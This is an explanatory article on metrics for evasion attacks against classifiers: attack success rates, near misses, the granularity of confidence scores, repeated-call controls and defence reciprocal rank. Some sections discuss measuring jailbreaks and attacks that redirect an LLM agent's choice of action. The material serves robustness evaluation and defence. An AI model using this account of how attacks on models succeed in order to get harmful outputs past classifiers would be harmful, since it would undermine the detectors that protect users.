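# Confidence-aware metrics for evasion attacks

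## What a count of successful evasions leaves out

In an evasion attack, an attacker changes an input so that a trained classifier gives it the wrong label. The attacker doesn't change the classifier itself, which is how NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes evasion from poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data or the model. Researchers demonstrated evasion on spam filters in 2004, and by 2013 two groups had found general methods for producing such inputs against neural networks.

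A malware detector, a typical target of evasion attacks, reads a file and estimates whether it is malicious. To get a malicious program past the detector, an attacker might copy in text from harmless programs or rearrange parts of the file, but the program must still work. An image classifier assigns a photograph to one of many classes, such as breeds of dog. An attacker shifts the pixel values slightly, so that the picture looks the same to a person but the classifier assigns it to a different class. In both cases, the clean input is the item before the change, the attacked input is the item after it, and the correct label is the item's true class, regardless of the classifier's output.

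Researchers usually score an attack by counting the inputs that the classifier mislabels. Confidence-aware metrics also use the scores the classifier uses to choose a label, so they can capture an attack that lowers the correct label's score without changing the prediction. One such metric, defence reciprocal rank (DRR), combines the probability of the true class with its rank among the classifier's predictions.

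### From probabilities to labels

A classifier computes a score for each class, and most modern systems convert these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The classifier's confidence in a class is the probability or score it gives that class. This confidence can differ from the chance of being right. For example, a detector may give 0.9 to a thousand files and be right about far fewer than 900 of them. The class with the highest probability has rank 1, the next highest has rank 2, and so on.

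A decision rule then turns the numbers into a label. With many classes, the usual rule picks the class at rank 1. A malware detector has only two classes, so if it gives probability p to "malicious" it gives 1 − p to "benign", and the rule is a comparison with an operating threshold t:

flag the file if p ≥ t

At t = 0.5, thresholding gives the same result as picking the top class, except in a tie. Operators often choose another value to limit false alarms. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of Windows malware detectors, sets the threshold so that 1% of harmless files raise an alarm, wherever a detector's design allows it. If the threshold is 0.8, a file with p = 0.7 is not flagged, even though "malicious" is at rank 1.

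### Detection rate, its drop and attack success rate

The detection rate is the share of malicious files that the detector flags:

detection rate = malicious files flagged / all malicious files

An evaluator measures it on the clean files and again on the attacked ones. The difference is the detection-rate drop:

detection-rate drop = detection rate on clean files − detection rate on attacked files

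The attack success rate (ASR) looks only at the files that the attacker had some reason to change, namely those that the detector caught in the first place:

ASR = files flagged when clean and missed when attacked / files flagged when clean

*PhantomCall* (2026), which presents an attack of this kind, describes ASR as the most commonly used metric for attacks on malware classifiers. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) explains that the restricted denominator separates the effect of the attack from the detector's ordinary failures.

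Suppose a detector flags 900 of 1,000 clean malicious files. After the attack it flags 720, all from the original 900. The detection rate falls from 90% to 72%, a drop of 18 percentage points, while the ASR is 180 out of 900, or 20%. As long as no missed file becomes a flagged one, the drop equals the clean detection rate times the ASR. Some papers define the terms differently. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) divides the mislabelled attacked inputs by all inputs, which would give 28% here because the 100 files the detector missed before the attack also count as successes. It also subtracts the clean rate from the attacked rate, so a more evasive attack has a more negative number. Readers therefore have to check the denominator before comparing attack success rates from different papers.

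For image classifiers, accuracy usually replaces the detection rate. HEART Library's *Evaluation Metrics*, part of the documentation for a testing toolkit, calls accuracy after an attack "robust" when it is measured over all samples and "adversarial" when it is measured over only the samples the model classified correctly before the attack. The choice of denominator is the same as before.

### Ten files and a drop of zero

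All these quantities depend only on labels. In a hypothetical example, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 gives each of ten malicious files a score of about 0.9. Attack A changes the files but not their scores. Attack B lowers all ten scores to 0.52. Attack C lowers one score to 0.49 and leaves the other nine unchanged.

| Attack | Scores afterwards | Detection-rate drop | ASR | Mean fall in score |
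|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ten at 0.90 | 0 points | 0% | 0 |
| B | ten at 0.52 | 0 points | 0% | 0.38 |
| C | nine at 0.90, one at 0.49 | 10 points | 10% | 0.041 |

A and B have no successful evasions, so C is the only attack that works by that count. However, B lowered scores about nine times as much as C on average. Both orderings are valid. An attacker who needs one file to get through today should choose C, but a defender who wonders how much margin the detector has left would want to know about B's effect on scores, which the detection rate doesn't show. B's ASR of zero also depends heavily on the threshold, because the same scores would have given an ASR of 100% if the operator had set it at 0.55.

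### What the labels do not record

Each of the ten files under attack B is a near miss, an attack that fails to change the label but moves the score towards the point where the label would change. This weakening is the first thing a count leaves out. Some recent evaluations test for it directly. For example, *ALIBI* (2026), which attacks malware analysers built on large language models, compares the model's reported confidence before and after the attack for samples whose verdict stayed the same.

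A count of successful evasions also ignores how far each wrong answer is from the right one. *Evaluation of Neural Networks defenses and attacks using NDCG and reciprocal rank* (Brama, Dery and Grinshpoun, 2022), which introduced DRR, gives the example of a photograph of a green snake. One attack makes the classifier answer "green mamba", its second choice for the clean picture, and another makes it answer "baseball", its 117th choice. Accuracy treats the two errors alike. Brama and colleagues measure distance by the classifier's own ranking of the clean picture, assuming that a well-trained network has learned which classes resemble each other. This measure needs at least three classes, because a detector that can only answer "malicious" or "benign" has only one possible wrong answer for each input.

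A count of successful evasions leaves out how confident the detector was in each wrong answer. Malicious files that score 0.49 and 0.01 both evade a detector with a threshold of 0.5, but the detector is almost undecided about the first and nearly certain that the second is harmless. Some attackers aim for that certainty. NIST describes an early method that searched for the inputs a classifier would mislabel with the greatest confidence.

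Another picture from Brama and colleagues, of a toy poodle, suggests that a distant error can be less confident than a near one. On the clean photograph, the classifier gave 0.62 to "toy poodle" and 0.37 to "miniature poodle". A simple one-step attack roughly swapped the two, with 0.566 for "miniature poodle" and 0.428 for "toy poodle". A more elaborate attack, aimed at a class chosen in advance, made "snowmobile" the top answer and pushed "toy poodle" out of the top five. But "snowmobile" had a probability of only 0.005, because the attack had spread the classifier's confidence over hundreds of classes. A single number for "how wrong" the classifier is will therefore hide either the error's distance or its confidence.

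Metrics for some of this existed before DRR. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness*, Guo, Bao and colleagues (2021) included the confidence in the wrong class, the confidence left in the true class, and the gap between the predicted wrong class and the class with the next-highest confidence. They averaged all three over successful attacks only. That suits the study of wrong answers, but the averages can't be computed for attacks A and B above, which had no successes.

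### Why anyone would want the extra information

The best-supported reason to report the change in confidence is that it separates attacks with equal counts. In *Adversarial Malware Generation in Linux ELF Binaries via Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Hrdonka and Jureček (2026) altered malicious Linux programs to evade MalConv, a neural network that classifies files from their raw bytes. They reported the share of originally detected files that evaded detection and the mean change in the detector's confidence that a file was malware. Two configurations of their attack tied at 67.74%, with mean changes of −0.5006 and −0.4926. A third had a slightly lower evasion rate, 67.10%, but lowered confidence the most, by 0.5216.

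These gaps are small. MalConv had detected 155 of the 160 test files, so the difference between 67.74% and 67.10% is one file, and the attack chooses some of its changes at random. This evidence is too weak to rank the three configurations. The mean also combines files that escaped with files that did not, so it cannot show whether the third configuration lowered the scores of more files that were still detected or pushed the escaped files further below the threshold. The table of results does show that the two measures can give different answers about which attack is stronger.

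In a cleaner case, Brama and colleagues collected about 550 pairs of clean and attacked pictures for each of five attacks and kept only the pairs in which the attack had succeeded, so accuracy was zero for every attack. Their metrics still distinguished attacks that aim at a chosen class from those that accept any error. As expected, attacks aimed at a chosen class did more damage to the classifier's list of answers. Because the failures had been removed, this experiment supports using graded metrics to compare wrong answers but provides no evidence about near misses.

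A second reason is that analysts may not get to every alert. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) cites earlier work reporting that large organisations can see up to 232 security incidents a day, 51% of which are never resolved. If analysts work down a queue and do not reach the end, an attack that only lowers a file's place in it may achieve much the same as one that evades the detector.

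The argument holds only where the detector's score affects the order of the queue, and often its effect is weak or absent. The system that Freitas and colleagues built for Microsoft ranks incidents that other products have already raised, using their severity, the quality of the detector, the attack technique and the importance of the machines involved, rather than a classifier's raw score alone. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that such combined risk scores are common in production. *Risk Averse Alert Prioritization for IDS Using Subnormal Gaussian Fuzzy Models* (2026) includes ranking by confidence alone as a baseline, and warns that it can miss critical attacks that are harder to detect.

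A lower score can even work against the attacker. NIST describes a commercial phishing-page detector that sends inputs it is uncertain about to human analysts. Among 4,600 such inputs, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered, mostly by simple means such as cropping or blurring an image. In such a system, moving a page from "clearly phishing" to "uncertain" means that a human analyst will review it. Whether a lower score hurts the defender depends on how the system handles the input next, which an evaluator has to find out for each system.

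### The case for the count

In many deployments, only the label determines what happens to a file. The detector quarantines a file scored 0.52 just as it does one scored 0.9. For the operator, attack B failed all ten times, and a metric that gives it credit measures something other than protection.

A count also requires no access to scores. Many products return only a verdict, and the scores that others return may not be comparable. Of the 30 detectors that Ponte and colleagues evaluated, 24 reach their verdict by a majority vote over many altered copies or fragments of the file. Adjusting these detectors to the common false-alarm rate would have interfered with the guarantees that the voting provides, so the researchers left them unchanged. They could still count how many attacked files each detector flagged and place all 30 on one scale. They probably could not have done that with confidence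 scores, since 0.52 from one detector has no fixed relation to 0.52 from another.

However, counting successful evasions does not by itself make results comparable. Ponte and colleagues complain that earlier studies used different data, thresholds and attack settings, which made their detection rates impossible to compare. Even at the same false-alarm rate, two detectors will have different thresholds and catch different files, so their ASRs are calculated over different sets of files. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* deals with this by attacking only the files that every detector in the comparison catches. The drawback is that the test set then consists of the most confidently detected malware.

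Defenders of the count have one more answer, and it is a good one: repeat the count at increasing attack strengths. Ponte and colleagues define the detection rate at a budget ε, where ε limits how many bytes the attacker may insert or replace:

detection rate at ε = attacked files within the budget that the detector still flags / all attacked files

They then take the area under this curve, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as the measure of robustness. Two detectors that each achieved 0.99 on clean files, on a measure that combines missed malware and false alarms, had robustness values of 0.80 and 0.18. Such a curve can expose a detector that is close to failing, without access to its scores. In the ten-file example, a somewhat stronger version of attack B might take all ten files below the threshold at once, and its curve would drop sharply while attack A's stayed flat.

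Much of the argument for measuring near misses depends on what a drop in confidence means. Brama and colleagues suggest that lower confidence after a failed attack may mean that the network is now more vulnerable. *MaMaDroid 2.0* (Berger, Mariconti and colleagues, 2022), which applied DRR to an Android malware detector, goes further and says that such an attack "can be more easily improved into a successful attack", but neither group tested the claim.

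The idea that a near miss is easier to turn into a success is plausible when the attacker can see scores. Hrdonka and Jureček's program tries many changes to a file, keeps the three variants with the lowest malware confidence, and starts the next round from those. For this type of search, a fall from 0.9 to 0.52 is progress. An attacker who receives only labels sees "malicious" both times and learns nothing from the difference. Even with scores, the attack may have used up its effective changes on the way to 0.52, and the last few hundredths could be harder to remove than all the rest. Files that end up near the threshold may also have been easy to disguise from the start, in which case the low score would predict later evasion even if the first attack contributed nothing. The idea is therefore still a hypothesis, and testing it means attacking the same files again and seeing which ones get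 through.

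## Collecting clean and attacked scores that can be compared

An evaluator needs a record of how the system scored each file the first time, both to compare results when attacking the same files again and to compute confidence-aware metrics. Final percentages can't replace this record. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines attack success rates (ASR) for jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a language model comply with harmful requests. It reports that papers often define ASR ambiguously, and that this usually can't be corrected afterwards unless the original researchers logged their data in great detail.

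### One record for each item

For a hypothetical malicious file, the record might look like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| True class | malicious |
| Clean score vector | malicious 0.93, benign 0.07 |
| Attacked score vector | malicious 0.64, benign 0.36 |
| Clean label | malicious |
| Attacked label | malicious |
| Attack budget | at most 4,096 added bytes |
| Operating threshold | 0.60 |

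This file is a near miss. Its score fell by 0.29, and the detector still flagged it with 0.04 to spare.

A score vector lists the score of every class. With two classes whose probabilities add up to one, a single number is enough. With hundreds of classes, the probability of the true class isn't enough to determine its rank, which is needed to compute DRR. A metric that compares whole lists of predictions also requires the order of the other classes.

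The record should include the labels as well as the scores and threshold, because some systems don't base the label on one score. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight systems that screen text for harmful requests, hidden instructions or phishing. In one of its tasks, a fixed policy turned four probabilities and a severity score into one of four actions. The attack budget belongs in the record because a fall of 0.29 means more after 100 added bytes than after a million. HEART Library recommends reporting an attack's effect as a function of the attacker's effort, such as the size of the change or the number of queries.

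The clean and attacked versions of each item must also stay paired. Suppose a detector flags 80 of 100 malicious files before an attack and 80 after it. If the evaluator kept only these totals, the ASR could be anywhere from 0% to 25%. It is 0% if the detector flags the same 80 files both times, and 25% if it misses 20 of those files after the attack but flags the 20 it originally missed.

Pairing also prevents a change in the sample from looking like an effect of the attack. An attack tool may fail on some files, for instance because the altered program no longer runs. If those files count towards only the clean average, the two averages describe different sets of files. The evaluator should keep the failed files in the records, mark them as having no working attacked version, and compare scores only where both versions exist.

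### Choosing the denominator

Suppose that two detectors, X and Y, examine the same 100 malicious files. Before any attack, X flags 95 of them and Y flags 60. An attack then makes X miss 19 of the files it had flagged and Y miss 12 of the files it had flagged. Neither detector flags a file it had missed before.

| Measure | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Newly missed files / files flagged when clean | 20% | 20% |
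| Newly missed files / all files | 19% | 12% |
| All files missed after the attack / all files | 24% | 52% |

A paper could call any of these an attack success rate. The first measure shows the attack working equally well on both detectors. The second shows it working better on X, but only because X had more detections before the attack. The third makes Y look far more vulnerable, although the attack did not cause 40 of Y's 52 misses. The first is best for judging the attack itself. The third, which is one minus the detection rate under attack, is the figure that matters to someone choosing which detector to install.

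*Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) reports both ASR and accuracy under attack, which covers all items, for language models used as classifiers. On a set of true-or-false reasoning questions, the attack cut one model's accuracy from 60.1% to 32.7%. Accuracy fell by about 27 percentage points, but the ASR was 45.7% because it counts only the questions the model answered correctly before the attack, which were three-fifths of the total.

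As with the malware detectors, each system's ASR covers only the items it flagged without an attack, so the set of items differs between systems. Li and colleagues sent the same 100 phishing emails to every system that could do the task. Without an attack, Jev, a commercial model that generates no text and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of answers, flagged 62 of them, and the best language model flagged 81. Each email that evades detection under attack therefore adds 1.6 points to Jev's ASR and 1.2 to the language model's, and Jev's ASR leaves out some emails that the language model caught.

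The same restriction makes sense for changes in score, because a lower score on a file the detector had already missed doesn't weaken a correct answer. A near-miss metric should start with the items the system handled correctly when clean, and it must keep those on which the attack failed. If 90 files were flagged when clean and ten of them escaped under attack, only the other 80 can be near misses, and an evaluator who keeps only successful attacks discards them all.

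Keeping only the successes can also make a stronger attack look weaker. Suppose attack P gets ten files past a detector with a threshold of 0.5, each with a malware score of 0.10. Attack Q gets the same ten files through with the same scores, plus 20 files on which P failed, each scoring 0.45. Q matches P on the first ten files and succeeds on more files overall, but its mean score among successes is 0.33, compared with 0.10 for P, so P seems to fool the detector more thoroughly. A success-only average therefore can't rank attacks that succeed on different files.

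### Deciding what counts as a success

An evaluator should define a successful attack before looking at the results, because reasonable definitions can give quite different numbers. In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) tested Jev on 510 cases in which it had to choose a software agent's next action after reading text that an attacker could alter. With one call per case, an attack changed Jev's choice from the correct action to a wrong one in 3.3% of cases, but to the attacker's intended action in only 1.8%.

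*Attacking the First-Principle* (Sauger, Marion and colleagues, 2026) separates these two effects with four outcomes. It studies classifiers that judge whether two pieces of compiled code are versions of the same function. The attacker disguises one function as another, the target. The researchers check whether the classifier still matches the disguised function to its original, and whether it matches the disguised function to the target.

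| Outcome | Matches the original? | Matches the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | yes | no |
| Confusion | yes | yes |
| Evasion | no | no |
| Mimicry | no | yes |

Here, "evasion" covers only cases where the code loses its true identity without gaining the one the attacker chose, which is narrower than its meaning in "evasion attack". Sauger and colleagues count only mimicry as a success for a targeted attack.

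Their results show why one number isn't enough. Against the classifier GGSNN, 32% of attempts ended in mimicry and 39% in evasion. Against another classifier, jTrans, the figures were 36% and 16%. The attacker reached the chosen target slightly more often with jTrans, but GGSNN failed to recognise the original function in 71% of attempts, compared with 52% for jTrans.

Confusion is possible because the classifier makes two separate comparisons. A classifier that assigns exactly one label can't produce this outcome, but something similar can occur when success depends on a list of top answers. In a second test, Sauger and colleagues ranked known functions by similarity to the disguised one and counted mimicry when the target was among the top K and the original was not. Against the classifier Asm2vec, the mimicry rate was 70% with K = 1 but 46% with K = 10, because in another 46% of cases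 both functions were in the top ten. The attack and the similarity scores were the same for both rates, so the difference came only from the definition of success.

A malware detector with two classes can give only one wrong answer, so the distinction disappears. The evaluator still has to set the operating threshold in advance and, if counting near misses, decide how far a score must fall to qualify as one.

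### How small a change the score can register

The minimum fall can't usefully be smaller than the steps in which the score moves. These steps depend on where the score comes from:

| Source of the score | Values it can take | Can it show a partial effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | almost any value from 0 to 1 | yes, but changes near 0 and 1 look tiny |
| Logit | almost any number | yes |
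| Votes among k nearest neighbours | k + 1 values | only in steps of 1/k |
| Leaf fraction in one decision tree | at most one value per leaf | not if every leaf holds a single class |
| Probability of a language model's answer token | almost any value from 0 to 1 | yes, if the provider returns it |
| Votes over n calls to a language model | n + 1 values | only in steps of 1/n |
| Confidence figure that a language model writes | 101 values on a 0–100 scale, far fewer in practice | often not |

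Most neural classifiers compute a logit z for each class and convert the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j

Converting logits to probabilities compresses large differences at the extremes. In a two-class detector, a fall in the log-odds from 12 to 7 lowers the probability of malware only from 0.999994 to 0.99909. Rounded to three decimal places, these probabilities become 1.000 and 0.999, which hides most of a substantial change. Evaluators with access to the logits should therefore save them too. With several classes, they should compare differences between logits, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

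A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the k training examples most similar to an input and scores the input by the fraction of them that are malicious. With k = 5, the score can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. An attack can move a malicious file closer to harmless programs without changing its score until a harmless program replaces one of its malicious neighbours, which lowers the score by 0.2. With k = 1, every score is 0 or 1, so the score can't reflect a partial effect.

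A decision tree puts an input through a series of tests until it reaches an endpoint, or leaf. The score for a class is the fraction of training examples in that leaf that belonged to the class. If the tree kept splitting until each leaf contained only one class, every score is 0 or 1, so a detected file that is one test away from evading the tree gets the same score as any other detected file. Averaging the scores of 100 such trees gives scores in steps of 0.01.

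The easiest confidence score to get from a language model is the one it states when asked, but this is also the coarsest. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026), Qwen3-32B stated only eight different confidence values across a whole dataset, and more than half of its answers were exactly 95%. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) found the same pattern in six models. Each used between 15 and 28 of the 101 available values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its answers.

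If a model writes 95 both before and after an attack, the attack may have had no effect, or one too small to move the model to the next number it commonly uses. When the figure does move, say from 95 to 85, the underlying change may still be slight. A scale with more points doesn't solve this. In Dai and Wang's tests, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better on a scale of 0 to 20 than on the usual 0 to 100.

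The probability that the model assigned to the word or symbol of its answer is much finer, but Merdjanovska and colleagues list OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's Bedrock among the services that don't return it. Where token probabilities are available, the same researchers use them to refine a stated figure. Instead of taking "95" at face value, they average over all the digits that the model might have written in each position:

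confidence = 10 × expected tens digit + expected units digit

This treats the two digits as independent, which is only approximately true. Even so, the method produced at least 630 distinct values on each of four datasets, compared with at most 12 for the plain method. Repeated sampling is the usual alternative when a service does not return its probabilities. Four calls to a two-class system give only five possible scores, so an evaluator would need many more calls to detect a small effect.

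A coarse confidence score can weaken an attack that relies on it. Formento and colleagues guided their attack with a model's stated confidence, and their main method combined several guesses, each with its own confidence level. When they replaced this with a single stated number, the ASR on the reasoning questions fell from 45.7% to 25.9%, probably because small improvements no longer changed the score.

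The wording of the request also matters. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.126 between the confidence that models stated in two answer formats. The clean and attacked calls must therefore use identical instructions, or the effect of a format change could be mistaken for an effect of the attack.

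### Repeated calls and the unattacked control

Some systems give different answers to the same input, so a difference between one clean call and one attacked call may have nothing to do with the attack. Language models often choose their words partly at random, but variation can also come from the hardware. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tested small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. In one 16-bit number format, changing how many inputs the computer processed together flipped 0.1% of verdicts based on the prompt alone. It flipped 3.6% of verdicts made after the model had generated 20 tokens, mostly where the generated text had changed. With 32-bit numbers, no verdict flipped. A conventional detector reading a fixed file may therefore need only a quick check for this variation, while a system that generates text before it decides needs a proper control for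 it.

The control is to send the clean input again and score the second result as if it came from an attack. Li and colleagues sent each clean case in two of their tasks two more times. Jev changed its action on 1.0% of the repeats in one task and on none in the other, while the language models changed theirs on 4.0% to 8.6%. The researchers conclude that an attack success rate (ASR) of 5% is meaningless for a system that changes 8% of its answers without an attack.

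That warning is sensible, but the two rates count somewhat different things. Their rate of change counts any change of action, such as from "block" to "review" or from "pass" to "block", whereas their ASR counts only flagged malicious items that end up as "pass". A closer control would count how many of those flagged items pass when rerun without an attack. For a near-miss metric, it would record how far the true class's score moves between two clean calls.

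The control also needs the same number of calls and the same rule for success. If a system gets a clean item wrong 5% of the time, independently on each call, the chance of at least one error in five calls is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)^5 = 0.23

An "attack" that changes nothing would therefore succeed on 23% of items if one error in five were enough. Chouldechova and colleagues demonstrated the problem by sending unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 up to 50 times each, with its randomness set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study scored 88% on the same model, also counting any success in about 50 attempts. The two studies judged success with different systems, so the five-point gap is not exact, but repetition could explain most of the method's apparent success.

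Wu and Lim avoid this by averaging. In their repeated experiments, they called Jev five times for each of the 510 cases under each condition, clean or attacked, and averaged the probabilities within a case before comparing conditions:

case average = sum of the five probabilities / 5

mean effect = sum over all cases of (attacked average − clean average) / 510

They calculate this separately for the attacker's action and for the safe action, which corresponds to the true class. Averaging within each case first makes each case count once. Five calls about one case mostly repeat the same information, so the 2,550 calls per condition are not independent.

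Keeping the calls grouped by case also shows whether an effect is consistent. In one condition, Jev chose the attacker's action in 51 of the 2,550 calls, or 2.0%. Eleven cases went wrong in at least three of their five calls, so a few cases were reliably vulnerable and nearly all the others were not, which the overall rate alone would not show. Wu and Lim use the same majority rule for the denominator, including a case only if Jev chose the safe action in at least three of its five clean calls. All 510 cases qualified.

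The researchers also guarded against changes in the service. They required one exact version of Jev, logged every request and response, and mixed clean and attacked calls so that any drift over time would affect both conditions. They also ran one set of attacked inputs three times, and the mean rise in the probability of the attacker's action was 0.0427, 0.0425 and 0.0428. Jev reports probabilities in steps of 0.01, so differences this small are meaningful only as averages over many calls.

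When an attacker tries many versions of an input and keeps the one with the best score, that score is partly luck, so the version needs to be scored again. Wu and Lim called Jev five more times on the versions that a search had selected. The mean probability of the attacker's action had risen by 0.041 during the search, compared with 0.035 on the fresh calls.

Selection can distort the clean scores as well. If a system's outputs vary between calls and an evaluator keeps only the items it got right on one clean call, it will have got some of them right by chance, and their scores will tend to fall on the next call even without an attack. Using the first call as the baseline would count this fall as a partial success for the attack. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the items with one set of clean calls and taking the baseline from another.

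## Calculating defence reciprocal rank and its list-based companion

Brama and colleagues borrowed both metrics from the evaluation of search engines. A search engine lists results from best match to worst, and an image classifier with a thousand classes similarly lists labels by probability. Defence reciprocal rank (DRR) measures the true class's position in that list and its probability. The companion metric, based on normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), compares the top of the list before and after an attack.

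### Adding a probability to reciprocal rank

Reciprocal rank is one divided by the position of the first correct answer, so if the first correct answer is in third place, the score is 1/3. TREC's *Question Answering Track*, part of a series of search evaluations that NIST runs, used it to score systems on 200 short factual questions. Each system returned up to five ranked answers per question and scored zero if none was correct. Its overall score was the mean reciprocal rank across all the questions.

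The same calculation works for a classifier if the true class is the only correct answer. But reciprocal rank ignores confidence. A true class in first place scores 1 whether its probability is 0.99 or 0.40, so an attack that weakens the right answer without displacing it has no effect on the score. DRR adds the missing information:

DRR = (1 + P) / (R + 1)

Here R is the rank of the true class and P is its probability. The formula looks arbitrary, but it has a useful property. If the true class is at rank R, each of the R − 1 classes above it has a probability of at least P. Together these R classes hold at least R × P, and all the probabilities add up to 1, so P can't exceed 1/R. Putting P = 1/R into the formula gives exactly 1/R, and putting P = 0 gives 1/(R + 1). Therefore:

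1/(R + 1) ≤ DRR ≤ 1/R

| Rank of the true class | Lowest DRR | Highest DRR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.100 |

Each rank has its own band. Neighbouring bands touch only where the true class has a probability of exactly zero, which the softmax function never produces. A picture with a better rank therefore always has a higher DRR, and the probability only determines where the score falls within the band. Rearranging the formula makes this explicit:

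DRR = 1/R − (1/R − P) / (R + 1)

The first term is the ordinary reciprocal rank. The second penalises the gap between the true class's probability and the highest probability possible at that rank.

Confidence matters most at rank 1, where the band covers half the scale, compared with a thirtieth at rank 5. This makes the metric useful for studying near misses, because a failed attack on a classifier that picks the top class leaves the true class at rank 1.

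Because DRR strictly prioritises rank over confidence, it can give a higher score when the true class has much less confidence. If an attack spread the classifier's confidence over hundreds of classes but left the true class first with a probability of 0.005, DRR would be 0.5025. A true class in second place with a probability of 0.45 would score 0.483. That order is right for a user who needs only the top answer, but backwards for one who wants to know how much confidence in the correct answer remains after the attack.

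DRR also changes abruptly when the predicted label does. If the two leading classes for an image each have a probability of about 0.5, its DRR is about 0.75 when the true class is just ahead and about 0.5 when it is just behind. A tiny change in the scores can cause that drop, so a fall in DRR isn't proportional to the change in the classifier's output. For the same reason, evaluators need a rule for exact ties, which are rare with softmax probabilities but common with the coarse scores of a nearest-neighbour classifier or a small number of votes. They can give tied classes the better, worse or average rank, as long as they use the same rule for clean and attacked inputs.

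### The toy poodle, step by step

The toy poodle photograph from Brama and colleagues shows how this works on real predictions. The simpler attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), shifts every pixel once, by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the classifier's error. The more elaborate one, a targeted Carlini–Wagner attack, searches for a small change that produces a label chosen in advance.

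| Picture | Rank of "toy poodle" | Probability | Calculation | DRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0.62 | 1.62 / 2 | 0.81 |
| After FGSM | 2 | 0.428 | 1.428 / 3 | 0.476 |
| After targeted Carlini–Wagner | outside the top five | – | set to zero | 0 |

The classifier labels the clean picture correctly but gives "toy poodle" a probability of only 0.62, so the clean DRR is below 1. An attacked DRR therefore means little without the clean DRR of the same picture. Here the attack reduces DRR by 0.334. A picture with a clean probability of 0.95 would have a clean DRR of 0.975, and an attack that lowered it to the same 0.476 would reduce it by 0.499.

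The rearranged formula shows where the 0.334 drop in DRR comes from. On the clean picture, the reciprocal rank is 1 and the penalty is 0.19. After FGSM, the reciprocal rank is 0.5 and the penalty is only 0.024, because the true class's probability, 0.428, is close to 0.5, the maximum for second place. The lower rank reduces DRR by 0.5, and the smaller penalty offsets about 0.166 of that. An attack that lowered the true class's probability by the same 0.192 but left it in first place would reduce DRR by only 0.096.

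### The cut-off

DRR is zero in the last row because Brama and colleagues set it to zero, instead of applying the formula, when the true class is outside the top k predictions. In the poodle example, k is 5. The question-answering evaluation also had a limit of five, but there it was part of the task, since systems returned no more than five answers. A classifier scores every class, so the evaluator chooses the cut-off for DRR.

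The cut-off after fifth place creates a jump in DRR. A true class in fifth place has a DRR of at least 0.167, while one in sixth place has zero, although the formula would give it between 0.143 and 0.167. For the Carlini–Wagner picture, the top answer had a probability of 0.005, so "toy poodle" could have no more than that, and its DRR without the cut-off would be at most 1.005 / 7, or 0.144. The cut-off also gives sixth place and six-hundredth place the same score, which is reasonable if users see only a short list of suggestions but harder to justify if the aim is to measure how thoroughly an attack removed the correct answer.

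The definition is also slightly ambiguous. The paper's text gives credit to a true class "within" the top k, but the printed formula requires its rank to be less than k. With k = 5, the formula would give zero to a true class in fifth place, and with k = 1 it would give zero to every picture, including those the classifier labels correctly. The reading in the text is the sensible one. Anyone reporting DRR should still state k and whether rank k counts, because the two readings differ by up to 0.2 on pictures where the true class is fifth.

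### Scoring the whole list with NDCG

DRR depends only on the true class. In the Carlini–Wagner picture, it would have been zero whether the new top answer was "snowmobile" or another breed of dog. The NDCG-based metric covers the other answers.

In search evaluation, NDCG starts with human judgements of how relevant each document is to a query. The relevance of each result is divided by a number that grows with its position, and the results are added up:

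DCG = sum over positions i of relevance_i / log2(i + 1)

DCG divides a document's gain by 1 at the first position, 1.585 at the second, 2 at the third and 2.585 at the fifth, so a relevant document contributes more near the top. NDCG is the total divided by the DCG of the best possible ordering, so a perfect list scores 1. The base of the logarithm cancels in this division.

Because no human grades a photograph's labels by relevance, Brama and colleagues take relevance from the classifier's predictions on the clean picture and treat that list as the ideal one. The evaluator sets one cut-off for how many clean predictions count as relevant and another for how many positions of the attacked list to score.

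A simplified version shows the steps. Give the clean top five classes relevance grades of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and every other class zero. The DCG of the clean list is then:

5/1 + 4/1.585 + 3/2 + 2/2.322 + 1/2.585 = 10.27

If an attack swaps the first two classes and leaves the other three in place, the DCG becomes:

4/1 + 5/1.585 + 3/2 + 2/2.322 + 1/2.585 = 9.90

The NDCG over five positions is 9.90 / 10.27, or 0.964. It is 4/5, or 0.8, over the first position alone. The table compares this swap with two other hypothetical attacks, again with a DRR cut-off of five. The true class has a probability of 0.428 where it ranks second, as in the FGSM picture.

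| Attacked list | NDCG, first position | NDCG, five positions | DRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first two classes swap | 0.80 | 0.964 | 0.476 |
| An unrelated class takes first place and the others move down one | 0 | 0.703 | 0.476 |
| The true class drops out, the others move up one and an unrelated class comes fifth | 0.80 | 0.713 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same DRR because the true class has the same rank and probability in both, although one new answer was originally ranked second by the classifier and the other is unrelated to the picture. In the third row, DRR is zero because the correct answer is gone, but the new top answer is still closely related to it. DRR is better suited to checking whether the correct answer is still available, and NDCG to measuring how bad the new answers are.

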